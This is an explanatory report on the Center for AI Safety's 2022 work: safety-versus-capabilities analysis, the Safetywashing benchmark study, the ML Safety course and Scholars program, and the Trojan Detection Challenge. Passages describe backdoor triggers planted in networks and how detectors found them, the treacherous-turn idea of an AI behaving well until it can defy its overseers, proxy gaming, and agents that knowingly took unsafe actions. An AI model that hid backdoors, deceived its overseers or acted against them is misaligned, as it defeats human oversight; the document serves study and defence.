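| Effect on the balance | Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls, so safety improves without a gain in capabilities |
| How it might speed up capabilities | Other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models |

The last answer shows a problem with the sheet. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of image classifiers, but later work on language models used it to improve overall performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the capabilities boxes blank because they considered this a one-off gain that was not part of the original paper. That may be fair to the original researchers, but it means a project can pass the test and still have a capabilities externality that nobody could have measured when it was published.

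All five examples also pass, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had co-written two of the papers. On the sheet for one, Jiminy Cricket, they reported contributing to capabilities research by modifying a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They left the box unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups. This is a reasonable defense of a small change, though most researchers could say something similar about most of their work. A few examples of papers that fail would have made the standard clearer. The center later offered prizes for papers that included such an analysis, which at least gave authors a reason to think about the questions.

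### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

Some researchers argue that the most important safety problems will appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to build such systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that existing systems had plenty of important problems to study. They added that the rest of the field was advancing capabilities anyway, and safety researchers could use the results once they arrived. Hendrycks and Woodside allowed that gains in capabilities might be worth accepting if safety research ever became impossible without them, but didn't think that point had come.

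Hendrycks and Mazeika also questioned the argument that a company with good motives should race to build powerful AI before anyone less careful does. They doubted that any company could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they thought the money needed to stay ahead might reduce risk more if it went into safety research.

A harder objection is that customers and regulators are more willing to accept a system that seems safe, so even safety research with no effect on capabilities could bring dangerous systems into use sooner. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded this but thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They added that if researchers avoided everything that might speed up AI, they could not even discuss existential risk in public, since that also attracts attention and investment. The reply is reasonable, but they did not estimate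 the size of either effect.

The sheet's criteria also conflict. A method that reduces performance gets a tick for being vulnerable to competition, because companies will be tempted to leave it out, but one that improves performance gets ticks for its externalities. The ideal method leaves performance almost unchanged, which is hard to achieve, and developers have no commercial reason to adopt it unless someone asks for the safety.

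Training on human preferences is the obvious test case. OpenAI used it in building ChatGPT later in 2022. The training made the product far more useful and helped start a commercial race, which is roughly what Hendrycks feared from such work. Developers also used it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and they adopted it quickly because it improved their products. Someone who cares mainly about whether a safety method gets used could reasonably call this a success. The best argument on Hendrycks's side is that companies will pay for such methods anyway, so a charity or an academic can probably add more by working on methods that companies have no reason to fund.

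### The "Safetywashing" study

In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-authors had relied mostly on argument to judge which research areas could be separated from capabilities. Two years later, a team led from the center tried to measure that separation. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), was published at NeurIPS, with Hendrycks as the last of twelve authors. The title refers to presenting gains in capabilities as progress on safety.

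They tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. First they collected each model's scores on twelve tests of capabilities, such as MMLU and MATH, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is

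$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Finally, the team ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation ranges from −100 percent for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. The team treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

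Readers can compare several of the results with what Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in 2022. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behavior.

| View in 2022 | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities in chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on preferences rewards smarter models | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| Truthfulness is partly just accuracy | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
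| More capable models understand ethics better | ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 82.2% |
| More capable models are likelier to seek power | MACHIAVELLI, power score (text adventure games) | −46.1% |
| More capable models may find dishonesty more useful | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |

All five results point in the direction Hendrycks and his co-authors had expected, and the evidence for another of their predictions was even stronger. In the fifth essay, Hendrycks and Woodside had warned against judging calibration by the Brier score, a popular measure of error in a model's stated probabilities. A model that is right half the time and always states 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent. On questions with two possible answers, the second model gets a better Brier score (0.09 versus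 0.25, where lower is better) only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration.

The result for ETHICS is awkward for Hendrycks, because he had helped create the benchmark and had recommended machine ethics as a way around the problem with preferences. It doesn't refute his recommendation, though. The study found that more capable models score better on ETHICS, but it didn't test whether teaching a model ethics makes it better at mathematics, which would be an externality from safety work to capabilities. Still, a developer could raise its ETHICS score simply by training a larger model, so the score is poor evidence of safety work. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test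 measure how models tend to behave. They immediately warned that untested distinctions like this "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", which is a harsh standard to apply to the 2022 essays.

Two benchmarks used in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, had correlations with capabilities of 77.7 and 88.8 percent. The main tests of bias had low correlations. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that accompanied the study, reported that around half of the benchmarks overall were highly correlated with capabilities, and advised researchers to concentrate on safety problems that making models larger doesn't solve by itself.

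These figures are less precise than the decimal places suggest. With 26 models, the 33 percent correlation measured for one of the bias tests is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to just over 60 percent. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to make correlations stronger than they would be among a few leading systems. Counting −66.8 percent as "low" is also odd, because sycophancy is clearly not independent of capabilities, even if a developer can't pass off a larger model as progress on it.

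### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated this kind of comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, but looked at how the benchmarks relate to each other. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. A safety benchmark can therefore have a low correlation with capabilities and still be a poor measure of the concept it is named after. Ren and colleagues had made the same point, but someone who only looks for low correlations could easily forget it.

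Both studies found that a bias test called BBQ partly measures capabilities instead of bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person is probably relying on a stereotype. Others state the answer and mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capabilities of −37.3 percent for the first kind and 76.8 percent for the second, and they criticized Google DeepMind for reporting the second kind as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ is still often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a commercial model.

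Researchers have meanwhile turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agent behavior, 24 of which measure only safety, so their scores can't distinguish a careful agent from an incapable one. Several benchmarks have given preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In several others, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, which fits the distinction between moral knowledge and behavior better than one might have expected from Ren and colleagues' warning.

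*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, notes that the 2024 study did not rerun agents under matched conditions, which would separate safety from capability more directly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, concludes that their developers still overlook established methods from safety engineering, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had urged machine learning researchers to adopt in 2022.

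## Summer 2022: the safety course and the ML Safety Scholars program

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted thousands of new safety researchers, but in early 2022 newcomers had no obvious place to learn the experimental side of the subject. Hendrycks spent eight months preparing a course, "Introduction to ML Safety", which the center announced on 6 August 2022 and put online for free. By then the center was already testing the course in ML Safety Scholars, a program in which it paid mostly undergraduate students to spend the summer learning machine learning.

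Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals course already existed. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the center called it the best resource for a conceptual overview and credited it with teaching hundreds of people. Hendrycks's course was meant for people who wanted to run experiments. It left out problems that researchers could not yet study with machine learning, however important they might be. It had lectures, readings and assignments, like a normal university course, so that professors could adopt it.

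Third, most existing material was written for readers who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk. The center thought this was a mistake if the aim was to bring in machine learning researchers, so its course explained the idea instead of presupposing it and left most of that discussion for the end.

### The seven sections

The course, as first announced, had 23 lectures, two of them still to come.

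| Section | Subjects of the lectures |
|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; review of deep learning |
| Hazard analysis | The components of risk; models of how accidents happen; black swans (extreme, unprecedented events) |
| Robustness | Deliberate attacks; black swans |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; emergent behavior |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion; machine ethics |
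| Systemic safety | Better decision-making; defense against cyberattacks; cooperative AI |
| Additional existential risk discussion | Overview; possible hazards; the balance between safety and capabilities; how humans and AI change each other; conclusion |

The four areas of the 2021 agenda are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness is a system's ability to withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks, and monitoring means detecting dangers such as unfamiliar inputs or hidden behavior in a model. Alignment deals with dangers in the model itself, such as wrong goals, while systemic safety deals with those in the setting where people use it, such as weak computer security. Students also had written assignments and five programming assignments on deep learning, attacks on classifiers, anomaly detection, trojans and machine ethics. In the machine ethics assignment,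 they used transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make moral judgments.

The assignment on attacks gives a fair idea of the level. An attacker may alter a picture x by a small amount δ, up to a fixed budget ε, and looks for the alteration that makes the model's error L as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\ y)$$

Here y is the correct label. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, one student's notes on the lectures, describes two ways to search for δ. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that increases the error, and projected gradient descent takes many steps. Adversarial training then teaches the model to classify the altered pictures correctly. The link to existential risk, as in Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet, was that an AI system may exploit flaws in its objective, such as a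 reward model that scores its behavior during training.

The lecture on power aversion was one of the two that weren't ready. Hendrycks and Woodside had given the problem one of their highest ratings, but the course was about experiments, and there were hardly any on power aversion to teach. The center promised the lecture for the autumn. *Schedule*, a copy of the course timetable from about early 2023, still has only slides for it, and the lecture wasn't on the syllabus for the following summer.

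### Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks put hazard analysis before the research topics, so that students would see each topic as a way of reducing some component of risk. The 2022 lectures used this formula:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Hazard exposure} \times \text{Hazard}$$

A hazard is a source of danger, such as a wet floor, and this term covers both how likely the floor is to make someone slip and how hard it is to land on. Exposure depends on how many people cross the floor and for how long it stays wet. Vulnerability is how easily those people get hurt, which is worse for someone with brittle bones. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the textbook that succeeded the course, splits the hazard term in two and adds up the results for every hazardous event h:

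$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{h} P(h) \times \text{severity}(h) \times \text{exposure}(h) \times \text{vulnerability}(h)$$

In a hypothetical example, a video site trains a recommendation system to maximize watch time, as a rough measure of whether people like the site. False claims about medicines keep people watching, so the system learns to recommend them. Hendrycks calls this proxy gaming, because the system does well on a proxy for the real goal but undermines the goal itself.

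Suppose 100,000 people with a chronic illness use the site before anyone intervenes, and one in a thousand of them stops taking a medicine because of a video. If stopping typically causes 10 days of illness, and these viewers suffer twice as much as usual because they have no doctor to ask, the total harm is 100,000 × 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 days. Noticing the problem in half the time would halve the number of people exposed and reduce the harm to 1,000 days. If a better training goal then halved the probability that a viewer stops the medicine, the harm would fall to 500 days, and also giving the viewers access to a doctor would reduce it to 250.

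The course linked each term to one of the agenda's areas. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety reduces risk more generally. These links are looser than the formula makes them look. In the wet floor example, the vulnerable party is the person who falls, but when Hendrycks applies the formula to AI, it is often the AI system, which can misbehave because of an attacker or a badly chosen goal. In the video example, a measure of success that is harder to exploit would count as reducing vulnerability, but it actually makes a harmful recommendation less likely and doesn't help a patient who has already stopped treatment.

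An engineer in the oil and gas industry had similar trouble. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, written about a month after the course came out, the engineer could not see how robustness reduces vulnerability, and pointed out that exposing a hidden hazard is different from reducing people's exposure to it. The engineer preferred a simpler formula, the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences, because preventive measures act on the first and reactive measures on the second. Hendrycks's textbook starts with almost exactly this formula before introducing the longer one, which he says is meant only to show that reducing any factor reduces the risk, not to be mathematically rigorous. That is a reasonable use, but it makes the formula a checklist, and a number calculated from it deserves little weight.

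The formula also works least well for extinction, the risk the center cared about most. A common extension divides the result by people's ability to cope, meaning their capacity to recover afterward. Nobody recovers from extinction, so the divisor is zero or close to it, and Hendrycks accepts that the resulting risk is astronomically large or infinite. This conveys that extinction is very bad, but half of an infinite risk is still infinite, so nobody can use the extended formula to decide which of two precautions is better.

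### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has an accident in the middle. On the left are measures that make the accident less likely, and on the right are measures that limit the harm if it happens anyway. For a rock climber who might fall, chalk on the hands belongs on the left and a cushioned floor on the right. For the video site it might look like this:

| Prevention | Event | Protection |
|---|---|---|
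| Train the system on a better measure than minutes watched | The system starts to recommend false medical claims | Detect the change and switch the system off |
| Test it for proxy gaming before release | | Send corrections to people who watched the videos |
| Keep medical videos out of automatic recommendations | | Help patients return to treatment |

The engineer, who knew such diagrams from work, thought the course had put monitoring on the wrong side. An alarm that detects a wet floor prevents falls rather than softening them, because people walk around the water or mop it up. Woodside, who had helped with parts of the course and commented on the review, replied that anomaly detection could detect situations too dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using the system there. This is a good reason to want anomaly detection, but it also sounds like prevention, so it seems to support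 the engineer's view.

The disagreement is mostly about which event belongs in the middle. If it is the system's first false recommendation, detection comes afterward and limits the harm, but if it is a patient falling ill, the same detector helps prevent it. Hendrycks notes in the textbook that the measures on each side depend on the chosen event. The engineer's other point is harder to answer. If the event is an existential catastrophe, the right side of the diagram is empty because no recovery is possible. A designer can still choose an earlier event, such as a system escaping human control, and ask what might be done in the time that remains.

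The course also covered the Swiss cheese model, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Hendrycks later gave an example with three measures that each stop 90 percent of the dangerous cases that reach them: training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an artificial conscience and having other AI systems monitor it. Together they let through one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This requires each measure to catch 90 percent of whatever the others miss. A request disguised well enough to get past the first measure may well get past the others, and the third would then add much less protection than calculated.

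### STAMP and accidents in which nothing breaks

The bow tie and Swiss cheese models both fit the view of accidents as chains of events, which Hendrycks and Woodside had questioned in their third essay. Some accidents don't fit that view, such as the 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the sensors in them registered this as a landing. The software then turned off the thrusters while the craft was still above the ground. Every part worked as designed, but the parts combined in a way that nobody had foreseen.

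The System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP, is an approach for such cases. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organizations that run it. Each level, from the regulator down to the machine, should keep the one below within safe limits. An analyst who uses STAMP therefore describes four aspects of the system, which for the video site could be as follows:

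- **The safety structure** is the set of conditions to avoid and the people or tools responsible for avoiding them. The site has a rule against dangerous medical advice, a program that flags complaints and a small team that reviews them.
- **Deterioration** is how this structure weakens over time. The program raises many false alarms, so the team raises the threshold for a review. Nothing bad happens, and a few months later it raises the threshold again.
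- **Process models** are what the operators believe about how the system works. The team thinks that harmful videos will lead to complaints, but viewers who believe a false claim have no reason to complain.
- **The context** is the pressure from outside. Managers receive bonuses for minutes watched, and a competitor is growing quickly.

No component has failed in this example. The recommender maximizes minutes watched, the program flags complaints and the team reviews what it receives. There may also be a feedback loop, since a recommender that learns from viewing figures collects the most data about the videos it already promotes. A bow tie diagram would probably lead the company to improve the detector. STAMP makes it more likely that someone will also look at the bonuses, which might well do more good. But STAMP doesn't estimate how much each aspect contributes. It is also easier to use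 for explaining past accidents than for predicting the next one, because people can nearly always find some weakness in an organization's culture after an accident.

Hendrycks states in the textbook that safety engineers largely regard the linear models as too simple and outdated, but the engineer said they are commonly used in industry. Both can be right, because a simple diagram may be adequate for a leaking valve. The engineer found the lecture's account of the linear models' drawbacks insightful, but complained that the course explained STAMP and then never applied it. This complaint seems fair, because the lectures on robustness and monitoring mostly teach ways to improve one component, the AI model, which is the approach the earlier lecture had told students not to rely on.

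### The engineer's other criticisms

The reviewer had never worked in machine learning, and had watched the videos but only browsed the review questions. Someone who did the programming would probably have understood some of the methods better. Still, a technically educated outsider is well placed to judge whether an introduction makes sense. This reviewer came to the course hoping for something more systematic than the rest of AI safety, and liked its practical approach.

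The main complaint was that the purpose of many topics remained unclear. The engineer wondered where robustness ends and alignment begins, and why a course on AI safety covered defense against cyberattacks. Woodside replied to the second question that someone could steal a model from a responsible developer and use it irresponsibly. The engineer also doubted that methods for classifying rotated photographs would help with much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed, but thought the methods could help show what robustness requires in general.

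The engineer also complained that some of the recommended safety work looked like capabilities work, since a classifier that withstands attacks seemed to be simply a better classifier. Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures, the same evidence Hendrycks and Mazeika had relied on in their x-risk sheet. He conceded that anomaly detection was somewhat more correlated with general capabilities. The engineer's mistake is easy to make, but a careful student made it after watching the lectures, which suggests that the course needed to explain the difference better.

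The engineer was also disappointed by the section on existential risk, which seemed to consist largely of famous people's opinions, without a concrete account of how present systems could lead to a catastrophe. Woodside said the section was unfinished. A reader of the review defended the section's brevity, arguing that the course had two audiences and that too much about extinction might put off the one interested only in the technical content. The engineer replied that it might then be better to drop the section than to include a weak version. Writing for both groups is difficult because a skeptical researcher who reaches the end of the course and finds mostly quotations could reasonably conclude that there are no better arguments.

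### ML Safety Scholars

Few people finish a difficult course on their own from online lectures, so Woodside organized a remote summer program for students who knew calculus and some programming, with no background in machine learning required. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for the program. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes it candidly and at length, mainly for future organizers.

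The center received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students. Students were to spend two weeks on machine learning with materials from MIT, three on deep learning with materials mainly from the University of Michigan, three on Hendrycks's safety course and one on a final project. Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. The teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week, two each. Guest speakers included Joseph Carlsmith, who had written a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

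The program took ten weeks instead of the planned nine. Students found deep learning harder than expected and fell behind, so by Woodside's estimate they spent only about two weeks on safety. In retrospect, he would have cut the general machine learning part, which students found less useful, and given more time to deep learning and safety. The weekly discussions also went badly, because some students left their cameras and microphones off. Partway through the program, Hendrycks suggested an assignment in which students read research papers, summarized them and found a real strength and weakness in each. Students were most enthusiastic about this assignment, and many said papers no longer intimidated them.

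Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out. Many of the dropouts had misjudged the workload. The application form asked whether they had 30 to 40 hours a week available, and they said yes, assuming the figure was exaggerated. It was often too high for the graduates, only 47 percent of whom reported spending more than 30 hours a week, but students without much background may well have needed more time than the graduates did. Students originally had to pass every assignment, but the center later let them skip two. Without that change, about six of the graduates probably would not have finished in time.

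Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two appeared to have enrolled only for the money and planned to copy everything. The center expelled those two without a stipend. Woodside wrote that he had naively assumed people involved in effective altruism would not plagiarize, but he found no significant difference between students with and without that background. Students who struggled with the assignments copied more often. He thought the stipend probably made the plagiarism worse but was still clearly worthwhile, because most graduates said they could not or would not have taken part without it. Only five said money was their main reason for taking part.

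Women were much more likely than men to drop out, with an odds ratio of 5.5. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, if 30 percent of the men had left, their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The women's odds would then be about 2.4, which means that 70 percent of them would have left. Woodside gave an 80 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 12, which is narrower than the 95 percent interval most researchers report. On the usual assumptions, the 95 percent interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 18. The size of the difference is therefore very uncertain, but it is unlikely to be pure chance.

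Compared with the men who left, the women more often mentioned other commitments or personal, family and health reasons, and the center also detected plagiarism among them more often. Woodside thought he should have contacted students who were falling behind, especially women, and should have offered extensions more actively. He was at first reluctant to grant extensions without a good reason such as illness. That policy tends to favor people who are comfortable asking for exceptions, so his explanation is plausible, though the program was too small to test it.

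### What the graduates said

At the end of the program, 44 of the 63 graduates (70 percent) said it had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said it had made them see it as less important. Woodside acknowledged that the survey was biased toward people who had stayed.

The bias could be large. The 44 graduates were 42 percent of the 104 people who either graduated or dropped out. The share of the whole group who came to think the problem more important was 42 percent if none of the dropouts did, and 82 percent if all of them did. The rate was probably lower among dropouts than graduates, because they had seen less of the material and because students who find a subject unconvincing have less reason to work on it for 30 hours a week. The same problem affects questions about how useful the lectures were or how good the teaching assistants were, because the people with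 the worst experience were the most likely to be missing.

Graduates had to complete the survey before they received their final stipend. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to confirm in a second survey, under their own names, that they had completed the first. The response rate among graduates was therefore 100 percent, which avoided the common problem of hearing only from enthusiasts. Students who had left the program did not have the same incentive to respond, because they had no final stipend to collect. Graduates may also have answered generously because they had just finished something difficult and were about to be paid, even though their answers were anonymous.

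The program also had no comparison group. The center had turned away more than 300 applicants and could have asked some of them the same questions in the autumn. If many of them had also become more concerned about AI over the summer, the program would deserve less of the credit. Woodside also wished he had included more counterarguments, such as those of the AI researcher Katja Grace. A change of opinion means less when it follows a mostly one-sided reading list. Readers had made a similar criticism of the center's competition for short arguments.

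Some graduates became less interested in doing safety research. Woodside did not consider this a failure, because many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. He has a point, since a summer is a short time to spend avoiding the wrong career. But if more interest and less interest both count as success, the question about interest can't show whether the program worked. What the students did afterward would be much better evidence.

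The center planned to survey them in the spring of 2023, which Woodside called the real test of the program. It is unclear whether the survey took place. An organizer quoted in *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a discussion of a different training program for safety researchers, thought it took 3 to 12 months to judge a participant's research and career. They also found it plausible that the best one to five participants accounted for most of a program's impact. If that is also true of ML Safety Scholars, the careers of a few graduates matter more than the average survey answer of all 63.

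The program was a poor test of whether the course could win over skeptics. The center had advertised it on effective altruism and AI safety forums and through local effective altruism groups, and admitted only a few students from outside the movement, so most of the first students were already familiar with people who worried about existential risk. Their reactions could show whether the lectures were clear, but hardly whether the lectures would persuade an academic with no interest in the subject.

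### From the eight-week course to the textbook

The center did not run ML Safety Scholars again in 2023. From 26 September to 18 November 2022, it offered only the safety course, to people who already knew deep learning. The course required at least five hours a week, including an hour of discussion with a paid facilitator, which addressed one of the summer's clearest failures. The center also divided participants into an introductory track and one for those who already understood the arguments about existential risk.

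Participants who were eligible to work in the United States received $1,000, or about $25 an hour at the advertised workload. The summer program paid roughly $13 to $17 an hour, but far more in total per person. According to *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, the next version ran from 20 February to 21 April. It had the same prerequisites and was online by default, with in-person groups possible at some universities. Another version followed that summer. By then "hazard analysis" had become "safety engineering", "alignment" had become "control", and the course included a new lecture on why natural selection might favor AI systems over humans.

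The 2024 textbook, which its publisher dates 2025, is for a much broader audience. Hendrycks assumes no knowledge of AI and uses little mathematics. Safety engineering still has a long chapter, with the risk formula, the bow tie and STAMP, but the technical problems of individual AI systems take up only one chapter of eight. Much of the rest deals with ethics, conflict and cooperation, and regulation. Students can't learn to program an attack on an image classifier from the book, as they could from the 2022 course. But it does develop the idea that safety depends on organizations and competition between them, which the engineer had found in only one lecture.

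The center's current teaching follows the book. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, advertises an online course with the same title as the book, "AI Safety, Ethics, & Society", and the slogan "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". The center and the online education company Coursera also offer "Introduction to AI Safety", which covers what drives AI development, the main risks and how to govern them.

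## Autumn 2022: competitions, a workshop and a social at NeurIPS

Most of the students in ML Safety Scholars came from effective altruism, so the program did little to reach working academics. The center tried to reach them at NeurIPS. In addition to papers, the conference accepts proposals for competitions, workshops and social events. Accepted proposals get a place on the schedule and some of the conference's prestige. In 2022 the center helped run a competition, a workshop and a social event there.

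### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Suppose someone trains a network to read traffic signs and puts it online for others to download. It works normally unless a picture contains a small patch with a particular pattern, called the trigger. Then it always reports the same wrong sign, called the target label. People who download the network have no reason to put the trigger in a test picture, so ordinary testing won't reveal this hidden behavior, which is called a trojan. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants had to find trojans by examining the networks, without seeing any picture that contained the trigger.

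*The Trojan Detection Challenge* at NeurIPS lists eleven organizers, including Mazeika, Hendrycks and Dawn Song. The US government's standards agency had run trojan competitions since 2019, and recent detectors often scored above 90 percent on the usual kinds of trojan. But theorists had just shown that, in simple cases, an attacker could plant a trojan that was practically undetectable. The organizers wanted to know whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage.

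On the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the organizers also gave a reason related to existential risk. An advanced AI system might behave well while people can still correct it, then turn against them once it has enough power. Safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and the organizers considered trojans its closest existing analogue. The analogy is partial, because somebody plants a trojan and chooses a fixed trigger, while a deceptive system would presumably acquire the behavior during training and could wait for any situation where it expected to succeed. Researchers can also make as many trojaned networks as they like for practice, but in 2022 they had no collection of deceptive AI systems to learn from.

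In the main track, entrants worked with 3,000 image classifiers, half of which contained a trojan. The organizers had trained them on four standard image datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. A third of the networks came with labels showing which had trojans, according to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). Entrants used these labeled networks to build a detector, tried it on another third and submitted predictions for the rest. Each example was an entire network, which contains far more numbers than a picture, so the sign of a trojan could be a faint pattern among them.

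Two other tracks each had 2,000 networks that all contained trojans. In one, entrants predicted the target label, and in the other they predicted the patch's location and shape. In another track, entrants tried to make trojans harder to detect, and the organizers used one of the best entries to create 1,000 networks for a final round of detection.

Entrants could not train additional networks, because this would have favored teams with more computing power. The organizers relied partly on entrants' honesty to enforce the rule, but also checked the winners' code. They banned exploiting loopholes too, such as accidental differences between files that an attacker could easily remove. Student teams that could not otherwise afford to compete could apply for $100 in computing credits.

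Open Philanthropy provided the $50,000 in prizes. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page, first place paid $10,000 in the main track, $5,000 in each of the other three tracks and $3,000 in the final round. Second and third places paid less, and the challenge also offered a few $500 awards, including one for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks. The winners of each track could also co-author the paper on the results and give a short talk at NeurIPS.

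### How AUROC works

A detector gives each network a suspicion score, and a higher score means that the network is more likely to contain a trojan. The organizers judged these scores by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In spite of the name, it has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one:

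$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the trojaned network scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one trojaned and one clean network}}$$

A tie counts as half a pair. Suppose a detector gives these scores to two trojaned and three clean networks:

| Network | Suspicion score |
|---|---|
| Trojaned A | 0.9 |
| Clean C | 0.6 |
| Trojaned B | 0.4 |
| Clean D | 0.3 |
| Clean E | 0.1 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. A scores higher than all three clean networks, which makes three correct pairs. B scores higher than D and E but lower than C, which makes two more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 83 percent. A detector that guesses gets about 50 percent, and one that ranks every trojaned network above every clean one gets 100 percent.

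AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a user can't work out from it which networks to reject. In this example, a user who rejects every network scoring above 0.5 will reject A, miss B and wrongly reject C. Lowering the limit to 0.35 catches B too, but still wrongly rejects C.

The choice of limit matters more when trojans are rare. Half of the networks in the competition had trojans, but in a public library of models perhaps one in 10,000 does. A detector that catches every trojan and wrongly flags one clean network in 1,000 would have an AUROC of at least 99.9 percent, but among 10,000 networks from such a library it would flag about ten clean ones along with the one network with a trojan.

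### The winning scores

193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. The organizers compared the entries with established detection methods, of which Neural Cleanse did best in all four contests below. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the pictures that makes the network give that label. If one label needs an unusually small change, the network may have a trojan.

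| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Predict the target label | Share correct | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect trojans, final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The difference in the first row is large. The final ranking used about 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The winning team, Exness, put about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with roughly 66,000 for Neural Cleanse.

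Locating the patch was much harder. The overlap score is the area the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover together. If both are 3-by-3-pixel squares that share a 2-by-2 corner, the score is 4/(9 + 9 − 4), or about 29 percent, which is close to the winner's average. The winning team often found roughly the right part of the picture but not the exact patch.

Exness calculated simple summary statistics for the parameters in each layer of a network, then used ordinary regression to turn these into a suspicion score. This worked well on three of the four image datasets. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised by how well teams did by looking directly at the parameters. They concluded that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving clear traces in the network, and that a trojan that fools every existing detector can still be easy for a new one to find.

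The second conclusion seems safe, but the first needs more caution. Entrants had a large set of labeled examples that the organizers had made in the same way as the networks in the test. Someone who downloads a single suspicious network has no such examples and doesn't know how the attacker worked. The best detectors may partly have learned to recognize the organizers' way of making trojans, in which case they would do worse on trojans made differently. Most winning teams also used different methods for different kinds of network, and it was still unclear whether a single method could do as well.

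The result is also a little disappointing for anyone hoping to understand neural networks better. The organizers had suggested that very good trojan detection would probably require some understanding of a network's internal workings. Exness got a nearly perfect score using summary statistics, which give almost no insight into those workings. The team did nothing wrong, but the entrants solved the benchmark without making much progress on the concern behind it. The contest to locate the patch was probably closer to the original purpose, and even its winners were far from solving it.

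The competition did better at finding talented people. One of the winners who co-wrote the paper gave an e-mail address at Exness, an online trading company, so the prizes evidently attracted people from well outside academic safety research. It is less clear that such people stayed. The center later assumed that engineers who took part would not change what they worked on afterward.

### The ML Safety Workshop

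NeurIPS (2022) received 106 workshop proposals and accepted 63, of which 48 took place in person at the start of December and 15 online a week later. The ML Safety Workshop was held online on 9 December. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists the organizers as Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Three of the five had helped write the 2021 agenda, and the workshop's themes were the agenda's four areas.

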